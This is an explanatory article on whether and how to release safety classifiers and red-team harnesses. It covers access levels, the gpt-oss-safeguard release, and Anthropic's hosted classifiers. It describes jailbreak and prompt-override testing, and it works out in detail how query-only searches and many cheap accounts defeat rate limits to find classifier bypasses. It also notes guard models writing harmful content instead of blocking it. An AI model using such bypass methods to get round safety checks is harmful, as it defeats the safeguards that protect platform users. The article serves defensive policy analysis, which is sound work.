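# Release policy for safety classifiers and red-team evaluation harnesses

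## What is being released, and what forms can a release take?

A safety classifier is a model that labels text or images as allowed or not allowed under a policy. Companies usually place one in front of a larger AI model, to check what users send, or behind it, to check what the model returns. The builders of a classifier need to know where it fails, so they usually also build a red-team evaluation harness: software that generates or loads attacks, runs them against a target, scores the results and stores them. (Red-teaming, a term that computer security took from the military, means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.)

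A release policy defines who outside the organisation gets the safety classifier and the red-team evaluation harness, and on what terms. It usually involves several decisions rather than a single yes or no, because both tools have multiple components, and each component can be released in several ways.

### How a classifier reaches a decision

Most safety classifiers have their policy built in through training on labelled examples. The classifier gives each new text a score, often between 0 and 1, for how likely the text is to break the rules. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system flags any text that scores above it. A false positive is harmless text that the classifier flags, and a false negative is prohibited text that it lets through. A bypass is a false negative that an attacker produces on purpose.

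Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose a forum receives 10,000 messages a day, and 100 of them are scams. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags 80 scams and 200 honest messages. At 0.3, it flags 95 scams and 600 honest messages. The forum then misses 5 scams a day instead of 20, but blocks 400 more honest messages. Even at 0.5, most flagged messages are honest because honest messages are so much more common. The right setting depends on how much each kind of error harms the forum.

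Some newer classifiers receive their policy with each request. In October 2025, OpenAI released two such models, called gpt-oss-safeguard, with open weights, meaning that the parameters are public and anyone can run a private copy without limits or logs. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* contrasts them with "prebaked" classifiers such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which come with fixed definitions of what is unsafe. The operator of a gpt-oss-safeguard model sends a written policy along with the content to classify. The model reasons through the policy and returns a label and, if the operator asks for them, the rule that applied, a confidence level and a short rationale. OpenAI recommends a policy in four parts: instructions on how to answer, definitions, criteria for what does and does not violate the policy, and short examples close to the boundary. The operator can change the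 rules by editing the policy, without retraining the model.

OpenAI's sample policy on spam shows how wording sets the threshold in such a system. The policy sorts messages into tiers of severity, and the cut-off falls between the descriptions of the allowed tier and likely spam. A vague boast like "This tool changes lives" is allowed because it could be legitimate. An unsolicited advert for gold rings is likely spam, "JOIN NOW" repeated over and over is high-risk spam, and phishing is malicious spam, which the classifier also escalates. The tie-breaking rules move an unclear case down one tier, which accepts more false negatives, and put anything involving fraud in the top tier, which accepts more false positives. The policy also calls for two labels, one for whether the text is spam and one for whether it asks for spam. "Write a sales blast message with 10 links" is flagged only under the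 second label.

All this reasoning takes time and computing power. OpenAI therefore suggests first running small, fast classifiers tuned for high recall (they catch nearly everything relevant but also produce many false positives), and sending only what they flag to the slower model. OpenAI adds in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform the slower model. So "the classifier" may be one model in a chain of several, and an owner can publish or withhold the policy text, the thresholds and the training examples separately.

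### The parts of a harness

According to the documentation for *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework for testing language models, a basic test needs a dataset of inputs, a step that sends each input to the model, and a scorer, which may be another model that grades free-form answers. A red-team harness needs the same three parts, here called seed prompts, a runner and a judge. It often also has an attacker model, which writes new attacks, and an archive of the attacks that worked.

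Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, describe a widely applicable open-source harness in enough detail to follow one run from start to finish. (Their names for the parts differ: they use "harness" for the runner alone, "probes" for the attacks and "detectors" for the judges.)

The runner reads a configuration file, picks groups of attacks and connects to the target, which can be a model on the same machine or a service across the network. It then sends seed prompts, which are prewritten attacks grouped by the kind of failure they are meant to cause. One run can send thousands of them.

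A fixed list has limited coverage, so garak also has an attacker model, which reads the target's last reply and writes the next message to try to steer the conversation towards a failure. Derczynski and colleagues built theirs from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, by training it further on conversations in which other models had failed. In dialogues of five exchanges each, it drew toxic replies from all seven targets they tried, at rates from 1.0 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 26.7 per cent for OPT 6.7B, an open model from Meta. Those targets are old now, so the rates are of little use, but it is still relevant that the attacker was far weaker than several of them.

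The judge labels each attempt as a success or a failure. Some of garak's judges look for particular words in the reply, and others are trained classifiers. For toxicity, the team used a classifier with a cut-off of 0.5, so the threshold problem also applies to the judge. A judge with many false positives records failed attacks as successes, and one with many false negatives makes the target look safer than it is. Derczynski and colleagues describe the measurement of their judges' performance as fragile.

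At the end of a run, garak writes a full log, a summary page, and an attack archive, which is a separate file with only the prompts and replies that counted as failures. garak can retrain its attacker model on the archive from its own runs, because the public conversations used for the first attacker model had become somewhat outdated as other developers trained their models to resist them. This matters for release policy because an attacker model trained on an archive carries part of that archive with it, so an owner who publishes the model but keeps the file private still releases part of the archive.

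Reports can leak in a similar way. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026)

One paper describes a system that sorts its findings by severity and shows them on dashboards, where a reader can click from an overall risk rating down to the individual adversarial prompts. Anyone with full access to such a dashboard therefore also has the archive of prompts.

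An adversarial test suite is a fixed set of prompts written to make a safeguard fail and used to measure how well the safeguard works. It is different from the seed prompts, although the two can look alike. The set stays fixed so that scores can be compared from year to year. Derczynski and colleagues are sceptical of such sets because they become less useful as developers get better at the specific behaviour they test.

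### From open weights to published results

Irene Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, replaced the usual choice between "open" and "closed" with six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable, and fully open. As a system becomes more open, outside researchers can examine more of it and its owner has less control over it. Her levels describe whole generative systems. For a classifier and its attack tools, it helps to divide releases slightly differently, by whether the user holds a copy and whether the owner knows who the user is.

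*Structured Access* (Toby Shevlane, 2022) covers the first of those divisions. Under structured access, the developer lets people interact with an AI system in controlled ways instead of handing over the system itself. The developer needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the system, or building their own version, to escape the use controls.

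Shevlane starts from the fact that a model file is both information and a tool. The owner can let people use the tool without giving them the information needed to rebuild it, much as a keycard opens certain rooms of a building. Sharing only some of the information works badly by comparison, because there is no "sweet spot" at which users know enough for the good uses and too little for the bad ones. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, out of concern about offensive output. Users either could not generate text with it or found replacement code online and had the full chatbot. People can also pass shared information on to others, and the owner cannot take it back.

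The table runs from most to least open. For harness code, prompts or an archive, read "open weights" as an ordinary public download.

| Form of access | What the owner can see | What the owner can limit | What the owner can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Nothing about private use | Licence terms only | No copy already downloaded |
| Gated download | Who asked for a copy and who got one | Who may download | Future downloads |
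| Anonymous hosted service | Requests and answers, without a name attached | Total traffic and what each answer contains | Any feature, or the service |
| Authenticated hosted service | Requests and answers, by account | Quotas, purposes and features for each account | One account, any feature, or the service |
| Tests run by the owner on request | Each proposed test, before it runs | Which tests run and which results go back | Future tests |
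| Published results only | No outside use exists | Everything except the published figures | Nothing already published |

Publishing a file does not guarantee that people can use it, so *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates release from access. It calculates that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, locally requires graphics processors costing at least $200,000. Hardware cost is a much weaker barrier for classifiers. OpenAI's guide gives instructions for running gpt-oss-safeguard on a user's own device, and many classifiers are far smaller. An owner who publishes classifier weights should assume that people can run them unobserved, since *Beyond Release* notes that locally hosted models are hard or impossible to monitor.

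A gated download falls between releasing a file and running a service. On Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts models and datasets, an owner can require people to share their contact details and accept terms before they download, which gives the owner a list of names. Hugging Face's *Gated datasets* describes the arrangement for data, which would suit an archive or a test suite. The owner can also reject a user later, according to Hugging Face, but this only blocks access to the page, and the user keeps any copy already downloaded. Solaiman calls gating unreliable as a technical mechanism because approved users can pass files to colleagues, though she still considers it a real barrier.

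In a hosted release, people can use the classifier while the owner keeps the file. If users must have accounts, the owner can set quotas, give different users different features, and block people who break the rules. Without accounts, quotas are hard to enforce because one person can pose as many. The owner also decides how much each answer reveals. A score gives the sender more information than a label alone, and a rationale that cites the rule gives more than either. The added detail helps both honest moderators and attackers.

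The owner of a hosted service can withdraw it, which hurts everyone who relies on it. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, will switch off Perspective API, a hosted classifier that scores comments for toxicity, after December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers no direct help with moving to a replacement. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, call it the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement in several research fields and document how dependent those fields had become on one proprietary tool. A harness that uses somebody else's hosted classifier as its judge could lose it in the same way, a risk that open weights avoid.

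If a developer runs tests on request, outsiders get some of the benefit of inspection without having a copy. Shevlane suggests that a researcher could send the developer an automated analysis tool, which the developer would run on the private model before returning the results. The researcher then has to trust that the developer ran the right tool on the right model. If the developer only publishes results, outsiders cannot choose the test. For instance, OpenAI's technical report lists scores for an internal classifier, Safety Reasoner, beside those of the two open models, but nobody outside the company can download Safety Reasoner to check its scores.

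An owner can move along this range over time, mostly toward wider access. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, studying the risks between stages. An owner can later offer a hosted classifier for download, but withdrawing the download would not remove the copies people already have. Access can also widen by accident. Solaiman records that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leaked 12 days after its first hosted release.

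For now, the owner of a classifier mostly decides alone how to release it. Shevlane acknowledges that structured access can concentrate power in developers, but suggests that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) goes further and proposes that regulating bodies administer the access tiers instead of developers.

### An invented example

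Suppose a small non-profit has built a classifier that flags scams and threats for online forums. The organisation is invented, and so are its circumstances. It owns six things:

- the classifier's weights, which fit on a single graphics card;
- a public endpoint, a network address where anyone can send text and get a label back;
- the code of its harness;
- an attacker model, which it trained on its own successful attacks;
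- an attack archive, with the bypasses it has found so far, some of which also work on other organisations' classifiers;
- a private test suite, which it uses to score each new version.

Forum owners want the non-profit to release the weights so that their members' messages never leave their own servers. A university group has asked for the harness and the archive so that it can check the non-profit's published error rates. Another developer wants to run the test suite on a competing classifier.

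The non-profit has to decide which of the six items to publish, which to host or share on request, and which to keep, and these choices affect one another. A quota on the endpoint does not restrict anyone who has downloaded the same weights. If the harness code and an attacker model are both released, a stranger with a copy of the classifier could use them to rebuild something like the archive. If the non-profit keeps all six items to itself, forums go without the tool and nobody else can check its claims. It has no security team, and some of its choices cannot be reversed.

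## Why publish a classifier's weights, and what do attackers gain from them?

In October 2025, OpenAI faced the invented non-profit's choice on a larger scale. It published the weights of gpt-oss-safeguard, a tool for other people's platforms, but kept private a more accurate classifier that it runs on its own products. Anthropic publishes none of the classifiers that guard its Claude models. The two policies are similar in that both companies keep the classifiers for their own products private.

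### The gpt-oss-safeguard release

The two models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, have roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. The Apache 2.0 licence lets people use, modify and deploy them freely, and OpenAI adds a usage policy. In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), OpenAI calls the release a research preview and says it wants feedback from the research and safety community. Its practical reasons are that a classifier which reads a written policy suits new harms, where the rules keep changing, subjects too subtle for a small classifier, and platforms with too few examples to train their own. For instance, a gaming forum could use one to find posts about cheating, and a review site could use one to find fake reviews.

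The main partner was ROOST, a non-profit that builds open-source safety tools. It spent months with OpenAI finding out what developers needed, testing the model and preparing documentation. SafetyKit, Tomoro and the chat platform Discord also tried early versions.

OpenAI had first developed the method for internal use in a model called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts on whether content broke a policy. At the time of the release, Safety Reasoner checked images and Sora 2 videos as OpenAI's models generated them, and reviewed text on biology and self-harm that smaller classifiers had flagged. In some launches, safety reasoning used up to 16 per cent of total computing power.

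In ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*, the non-profit describes gpt-oss-safeguard as a model "currently used" in some of the most consequential products for safety. That seems to overstate it. OpenAI calls the released models an open-weight implementation of its internal approach, and its technical report lists Safety Reasoner separately, with different scores:

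| Model | Correct under every policy (internal test) | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (unreleased) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b (the general model behind the larger classifier) | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

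In its internal test, OpenAI gives the model several policies at once and counts an answer as correct only if the label is right under all of them. A model that judged each of five policies correctly 86 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would pass on only 47 per cent of inputs, so a classifier that scores 46.3 per cent may still get most individual labels right. The other two columns use public test sets and an F1 score, which combines the share of flagged texts that were actually prohibited with the share of prohibited texts that the model flagged. On those sets, the released models come within about two points of Safety Reasoner. The unreleased Safety Reasoner is therefore better mainly on OpenAI's own, harder test.

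None of these figures measures how well the models classify content under attack. OpenAI did test resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its safety rules, but it ran the models as chatbots, a use it does not recommend. Its testers inserted known jailbreaks into requests for prohibited content, and a grading model checked the replies. The larger model avoided an unsafe reply in 98 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the subject, and the smaller one in 92 to 96 per cent. These results are reassuring about people who misuse the classifier as a chatbot, but they do not show how often an attacker can make it return the wrong label, which is the failure that matters to a platform.

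OpenAI says jailbreaks matter less for these models because it recommends them for internal use only. But a classifier on an internal server still reads text from strangers, including the people its operator wants to stop. The most relevant test in the report checked whether a user's message could override the operator's instructions. The larger model followed the instructions in 72.8 per cent of cases and the smaller one in 51.2 per cent, compared with 78.0 and 63.9 per cent for the general models OpenAI built them from. These results are discouraging, but they also come from chat tests, so they are only limited evidence of how the models would perform as classifiers.

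OpenAI took a similar approach in March 2026, when it published policies for protecting teenagers, for use with gpt-oss-safeguard. They cover subjects such as graphic violence and dangerous challenges. The company says in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) that these policies do not reflect the full extent of its internal policies or safeguards.

### The case for open weights

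ROOST argues that closed systems "concentrate risk" and that everyone should be able to study, modify and reuse the tools that keep online spaces safe. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, ROOST is a $27 million non-profit that builds for platforms without access to the moderation tools large companies buy.

A small platform can download a good classifier for free. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers on detection rate, false-positive rate, speed and cost. On plainly worded harmful requests, the best system was Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, an open-weight classifier from Alibaba. In its strict setting, it caught 94.9 per cent of them, with a false-positive rate of 0.0 per cent, in about a fifth of a second per prompt. The best general-purpose models caught about as much but took two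 to four times as long. The test set excluded borderline cases, which are much of what moderators argue about, so a real forum should expect lower scores.

Outside scrutiny is the other large benefit of publishing weights, but the evidence for it is more mixed. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten public guard models (another name for safety classifiers) on 1,445 prompts. A model in the Qwen3Guard family had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3 per cent, but its accuracy fell from 91.0 per cent on prompts from public benchmarks to 33.8 per cent on new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points, so the new prompts cannot simply have been harder for every model. Young also found that two of the ten models sometimes wrote harmful content themselves instead of blocking it, a failure few operators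 would think to check for.

Much of this scrutiny, however, requires only access to the classifier, not its weights. Waibl and colleagues also tested Lakera Guard, a commercial service, and found that it caught 95.3 per cent of jailbreak attempts but flagged 81.9 per cent of harmless prompts written in a similar style. *RELIANCE* (2026), a study of reproductive health information, covers OpenAI's hosted moderation model and two open ones. The researchers found, without a copy of the hosted model, that it flagged the question "How much kicking should a pregnant woman feel?" as violence.

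Publishing a classifier's weights lets outsiders test a version that cannot change between tests, repair the model as well as criticise it, and run a much harder test, in which the attacker has complete knowledge of the defence. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing machine-learning defences, that a defence which survives such an attacker will also survive one who knows less, while the reverse does not hold. Outsiders need the weights to run this harder test themselves; otherwise, the owner has to run it for them.

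ROOST also values permanence. It calls gpt-oss-safeguard a shared resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back", which will appeal to anyone who built on Perspective API and now has to replace it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) counts the same property as a risk. When outsiders found in 2025 that an update had made the hosted GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do this for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Developers who publish a flawed classifier can't roll back downloaded copies either, and some operators will never fix the flaw.

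### Objections to the release

A week after the release, Fortune published *OpenAI’s new safety tools* (Nolan, 2025). David Krueger, an AI safety professor at Mila, told Nolan that open models "can help attackers as well as defenders" and would make it easier to develop ways around these classifiers and similar safeguards. Nolan also raised the concern that companies that install the classifier may feel safer than they are.

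Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute accepted that there could be some problems in the short term but expected shared defences to become hard to circumvent in the long run. He also thought that OpenAI probably saw little risk to its own products, which have other safeguards, including teams who keep testing them. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, answered the objection by saying that determined attackers will succeed anyway. He said his group had accidentally found a method that got past the major developers' safeguards about 95 per cent of the time. He still thought it useful to publish systems that stop less determined people.

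Trager's argument works well for a forum that mostly wants to stop low-effort spam. It is weaker where a determined attacker can share a finished bypass with people who could never have found it themselves. Trager also treats success as yes-or-no, but a defender may care a great deal whether a bypass takes an afternoon or a month, and how long it keeps working.

Mavroudis's prediction depends on whether people use the open model to build better defences. ROOST, OpenAI and Hugging Face organised a hackathon in December 2025. In *Open collaboration in action*, ROOST thanks participants for sharing ideas and demonstrations and says it plans more events for 2026. This is an early sign that a community is forming, but evidence for Mavroudis's claim would be a later version of the classifier that attackers found measurably harder to fool.

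John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, raised a different objection in remarks to VentureBeat that Nolan quotes. He argued that any safety standard reflects the values of the organisation that wrote it, and that the whole industry would risk "institutionalizing one particular perspective on safety" if it adopted OpenAI's. ROOST answers that users of gpt-oss-safeguard bring their own policies. This meets much of the objection, but a policy always leaves some words open to interpretation, and OpenAI's training shaped how the model interprets them. Small platforms may also copy the ready-made teen policies unchanged.

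Nolan also reports a suspicion that OpenAI wanted to reduce a commercial advantage held by Anthropic, whose models had a reputation among business customers for stronger safeguards. OpenAI referred her to its announcement and technical report. This may have been a motive, but it has little bearing on whether the release was a good idea.

### Why Anthropic keeps its classifiers in-house

Large developers now commonly publish their guard models. Examples include Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, IBM's Granite Guardian, NVIDIA's NemoGuard and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard. *NExT-Guard* (2026) uses Llama Guard 4 and several of the others as standard baselines. Some developers require users to complete a licence form before downloading. OpenAI's older moderation models and Lakera Guard are available only as hosted services. Anthropic's classifiers are even less accessible. Waibl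 and colleagues left them out of their comparison because outsiders cannot use them separately from Anthropic's own models.

*AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes Anthropic's protections against people who want help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One set of classifiers checks inputs and outputs in real time. Slower, more powerful classifiers search the traffic afterwards for signs of a bypass. Anthropic also pays outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in the area. It hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for these jailbreaks.

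When Anthropic learns of a bypass, it can have a language model write many variations of it and retrain the classifier on them. To test this, the company took about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming and split them by date. Training on variations of the earlier attacks cut the success rate of the later ones from 11 to 0.53 per cent, but raised the false-positive rate on a set of difficult biology questions from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent. Producing a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, although deploying it could take days.

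This arrangement only works for a hosted classifier, because Anthropic has to see or hear of an attack and then replace the classifier for every user at once. An attacker with the weights could practise in private, and Anthropic would have no chance to notice until the attacker used the finished bypass. Anthropic does not make this argument explicitly. It says it shortened the public report to withhold proprietary information, details that could help attackers, and unfinished analyses, but it gives no separate reason for keeping the weights private.

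Its red-team results suggest how much effort it can take to get past a hosted classifier. In a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons, 339 people got past an earlier version of the classifiers on the first question. Only four got past them on all eight, and each needed an estimated 33 hours or more, with an average of 50. Anthropic cautions that the classifiers it deployed were smaller than the ones in the challenge and might be less robust. A more important limitation for release policy is that participants could only send queries. The report has no matching figure for attackers who hold the weights, and comparing the two would be the most direct way to measure how much protection secrecy provides.

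Trager's point that determined people get through is compatible with Anthropic's policy, because Anthropic expects some to succeed. It estimates that highly effective public jailbreaks for this material will be available on at most one day in every five to ten, and it relies on fixing them quickly to keep the figure that low.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and a classifier without a key

Mavroudis's belief that shared defences grow stronger has a long history in cryptography. In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. One, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, was that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The key is a short secret value that the users can change whenever they like. If the enemy captures a cipher machine, the army issues new keys, and the captured machine does not help the enemy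 read new messages.

Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning. They advise people who test a defence to assume that the attacker knows how it works, since nobody can count on keeping the design secret. The defender may hold back a small amount of information, like a cipher key, but it should generally be easy to replace after a leak and impossible to extract by querying the system.

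A classifier's weights are hard to keep secret and hard to replace effectively. Every label a hosted classifier returns reveals something about where it draws the line, at a rate that depends on the limits the operator sets. Anthropic can train a new classifier in under an hour, but retraining doesn't make an attacker's knowledge worthless, as changing a cipher key does. The new classifier has learned from mostly the same examples as its predecessor and will probably share many of its blind spots. Retraining is still valuable because Anthropic's result shows it can stop attacks similar to those already seen.

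Several researchers have tried to give classifiers a secret key. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, based theirs on a secret transformation and reported good results against well-known attacks, but they did not consider an attacker with full access. In *The Taboo Trap* (2018), the key determines which patterns of internal activity count as suspicious, and the defender changes it after it is exposed. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) uses a key to alter each image before classification, and changing the key requires retraining the model. All three proposals come from image recognition. An ordinary guard model for text is distributed as a complete file, with no secret part that its operator can change.

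gpt-oss-safeguard might seem to be an exception, because each operator writes a policy and can keep it private. A policy is certainly easy to replace. As a key, though, it has obvious weaknesses. Most platforms prohibit roughly the same frauds and threats, so an attacker can guess a good deal of the text, and can learn more by watching which posts disappear. Honest users also have a fair claim to know the rules that a platform applies to them.

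Kerckhoffs's principle still holds as a rule for testing. Because files leak, a developer should test a classifier against attackers who have its weights, even if it never intends to publish them. Publication would be harmless only if the classifier passed that test. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that other researchers had quickly broken most proposed defences, and Young's 2025 results give little reason to assume that current guard models would do much better against a well-informed attacker.

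### What the weights add in practice

Attackers gain the most when their target runs the same classifier they downloaded. Suppose the non-profit publishes its weights and fifty forums install them. A scammer can run the same file at home, see the exact score of every draft message and keep the one that passes, without anyone else seeing the failed drafts. That message may then get through on the first attempt at every forum with the same settings, and the non-profit, which has no logs from those forums, may not hear about it for weeks. Forums can reduce the damage by changing the threshold, training the classifier further on their own data or adding a different kind of check. Publishing the weights also helps the scammer less if the non-profit's public endpoint already answers unlimited anonymous queries, because the scammer could have tested drafts there, although the endpoint would have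 returned labels instead of scores and its owner might have noticed.

If the target runs a close relative of the published classifier, an attacker can use the weights to search for promising inputs in private, then make only a few live attempts on the real target. For example, someone could download gpt-oss-safeguard to prepare an attack on a product protected by Safety Reasoner. OpenAI's report includes no test of how many inputs that fool one model also fool the other. The models' shared method suggests that some would, but the gap of about six points on the internal test shows that their mistakes are not identical. An owner in this position can measure the overlap before publishing by collecting bypasses for the model it plans to release and running them against the one it plans to keep private. If most of them work on both, the release would expose the private classifier too.

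A classifier's published weights probably add little to an attack on an unrelated classifier. Weaknesses carry over between models. In one experiment in *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025), attack prompts written with a single open model got past several guard models about 82 per cent of the time on average, and a hosted OpenAI moderation service had the highest bypass rate. But that open model was Llama 3.1 8B, a general language model that anyone could already download, so keeping every guard model secret would not have prevented those attacks. This weakens the concern, which Nolan also raises, that open classifiers could make every AI model less secure. For that to happen, a newly published classifier would have to be a much better practice target than the models already available, and the experiment did not test whether one would be.

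An attacker who runs an open-weight AI model on their own machine gains nothing from the weights of a safety classifier supplied with it. Casper and colleagues note that a user with access to the model can trivially disable the classifier, so keeping its weights secret would not protect anyone from this attacker. Casper and colleagues still consider such filters very valuable to release alongside open models, because many people who run the models want to prevent misuse. A company that builds a public chatbot on an open-weight model can run the classifier on its own server, where customers cannot remove it. Those customers can still download the same classifier and practise getting past it, so the company should keep its own logs and add at least one check that did not come from a public download.

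## How much do rate limits and authentication protect a hosted classifier?

Even when a classifier's weights are private, every answer it returns reveals something about its decision boundary. A rate limit caps how many requests one account may make in a given time. Authentication ties each request to an account, and sometimes to a verified person or institution. Both slow the bulk collection of answers, but how much they slow a determined person depends mostly on how hard or expensive it is to open another account.

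### What each answer gives away

An attacker can build a rough copy of a hosted classifier's policy by sending it enough well-chosen texts and recording which ones it allows. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) approximated the policies that guard ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 using only the systems' answers, for less than $85 in fees. The copies were far from perfect. On jailbreak prompts, replies from the copy of ChatGPT's guard scored 0.201 for toxicity on Llama Guard, compared with 0.025 for ChatGPT's own replies. But a rough copy may be enough for an attacker who only wants to practise attacks privately.

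Services differ in how much information they return with each answer. A label alone reveals the least. It has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit, and usually less because the person sending the queries could have guessed most of the labels.

A category also shows which rule the text broke. OpenAI's free moderation service has 13 categories, including separate ones for harassment and harassment that includes threats. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) explains that each answer contains an overall flag, a flag and a score for every category, and, where relevant, whether the text or the image triggered that category.

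Scores reveal more than flags because they show how close a text came to the threshold. Two drafts that score 0.94 and 0.61 may get the same label, but the scores show their author which one is nearer to passing. A score with two decimal places has 101 possible values and can carry up to 6.7 bits. Kivlichan's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* says that OpenAI's scores now more accurately represent the probability that a text breaks the policy. This helps a forum choose a threshold, but it also lets an attacker judge more reliably how close a text is to passing. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* describes a hosted service that sorts harmful text into severity levels, a compromise between flags and scores.

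A written explanation usually reveals more than any other classifier output, because it can identify the rule and the words that broke it. But a vague explanation may be less useful to an attacker than a precise score.

If a hosted classifier returns less information, an attacker has to send more requests, but labels alone can be enough to find a bypass. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports bypasses found using only flagged-or-not answers. The attack required about $330 and 660,000 requests for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and $210 and 800,000 requests for GPT-5's input classifier. These costs are trivial, so any protection has to come from the number of requests an attacker must send.

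### How long a search takes

Suppose a search needs N requests. The attacker has k accounts, and each may make r requests a day. If p is the price of one request and a is the price of one account, then:

- time in days = N / (k × r)
- total cost = (N × p) + (k × a)

Suppose the invented non-profit has kept its weights private and requires an account to use its endpoint, and a scammer needs 200,000 requests to learn what gets past the classifier. A limit of 60 requests a minute allows 86,400 a day, so one account finishes in 2.3 days. A cap of 1,000 requests a day per account extends that to 200 days, but the scammer can open 50 accounts and finish in 4 days.

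Together, the two formulas show that an attacker who wants to finish in T days needs N / (r × T) accounts, which cost a × N / (r × T). Halving the limit doubles that cost, but a rate limit gives little protection when accounts are very cheap. At 30 cents each, the scammer's 50 accounts cost $15. To raise that bill to $10,000 for a four-day search, the non-profit would have to cut its limit to 1.5 requests a day per account, which no forum could work with. If an account cost $100, a limit of 500 a day would have the same effect.

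The same calculation applies to the real search against Anthropic's classifiers. Under a cap of 1,000 requests a day, 660,000 requests would take one account almost two years, but 165 accounts could make them in four days. At 30 cents each, the accounts would add about $50 to the $330 bill.

Bans make a search more expensive because they use up accounts. Suppose half of the scammer's 200,000 requests are flagged, and the non-profit closes any account after 50 flags. The scammer now needs 2,000 accounts instead of 50, however long they are willing to wait. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* used accounts exempt from bans and notes that repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned. Its figures therefore underestimate what an ordinary attacker would pay.

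Banning accounts for repeated flags suits a chatbot much better than a moderation service. Most chatbot users rarely trigger the classifier, so 50 flags on one account look suspicious. A forum that uses a hosted classifier to check its members' posts will send it prohibited text every day as part of normal use, so the non-profit can't close an account merely because it receives many flags.

Attackers do open accounts on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Anthropic, they wanted to train their own models on Claude's answers. A spammer would have far less money to spend. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each over the whole campaign, so a cap of 1,000 a day per account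 would not have stopped the average account even if it had made all its exchanges in one day.

### What real services allow

OpenAI's *omni-moderation* lists the limits on its free moderation service by usage tier, as of May 2026. The last column below applies them to the invented search, assuming each request is 100 tokens long, or roughly 75 English words.

| Tier | Requests a minute | Requests a day | Tokens a minute | Time for one account to send 200,000 requests |
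|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 250 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 40 days |
| Tier 1 | 500 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20 days |
| Tier 2 | 500 | No cap | 20,000 | 17 hours |
| Tier 3 | 1,000 | No cap | 50,000 | 6.7 hours |
| Tier 4 | 2,000 | No cap | 250,000 | 1.7 hours |
| Tier 5 | 5,000 | No cap | 500,000 | 40 minutes |

The daily cap slows the search more than any other limit, but it disappears at Tier 2. Ten free accounts working together would finish the search in four days. These figures may have changed, since OpenAI has renamed its paid tiers Build, Launch and Grow, and customers now look up their current limits in their account settings. OpenAI applies the limits to each organisation and project, so colleagues in one organisation share an allowance.

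OpenAI says it uses rate limits to stop people from overloading the service, share access fairly, and manage the load on its computers. None of these purposes involves stopping someone from studying a classifier's answers to find its weaknesses. A limit set for these purposes can be far too high to slow a patient search, and there is little reason to expect it to be low enough.

Microsoft's documentation from around 2024 lists a limit of 1,000 requests every ten seconds for text and image moderation, with higher rates available on request. At that limit, a paying customer could finish a search of 200,000 requests in 33 minutes. The free tier includes only 5,000 text records a month, so the same search would take one free account more than three years.

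### The price of another identity

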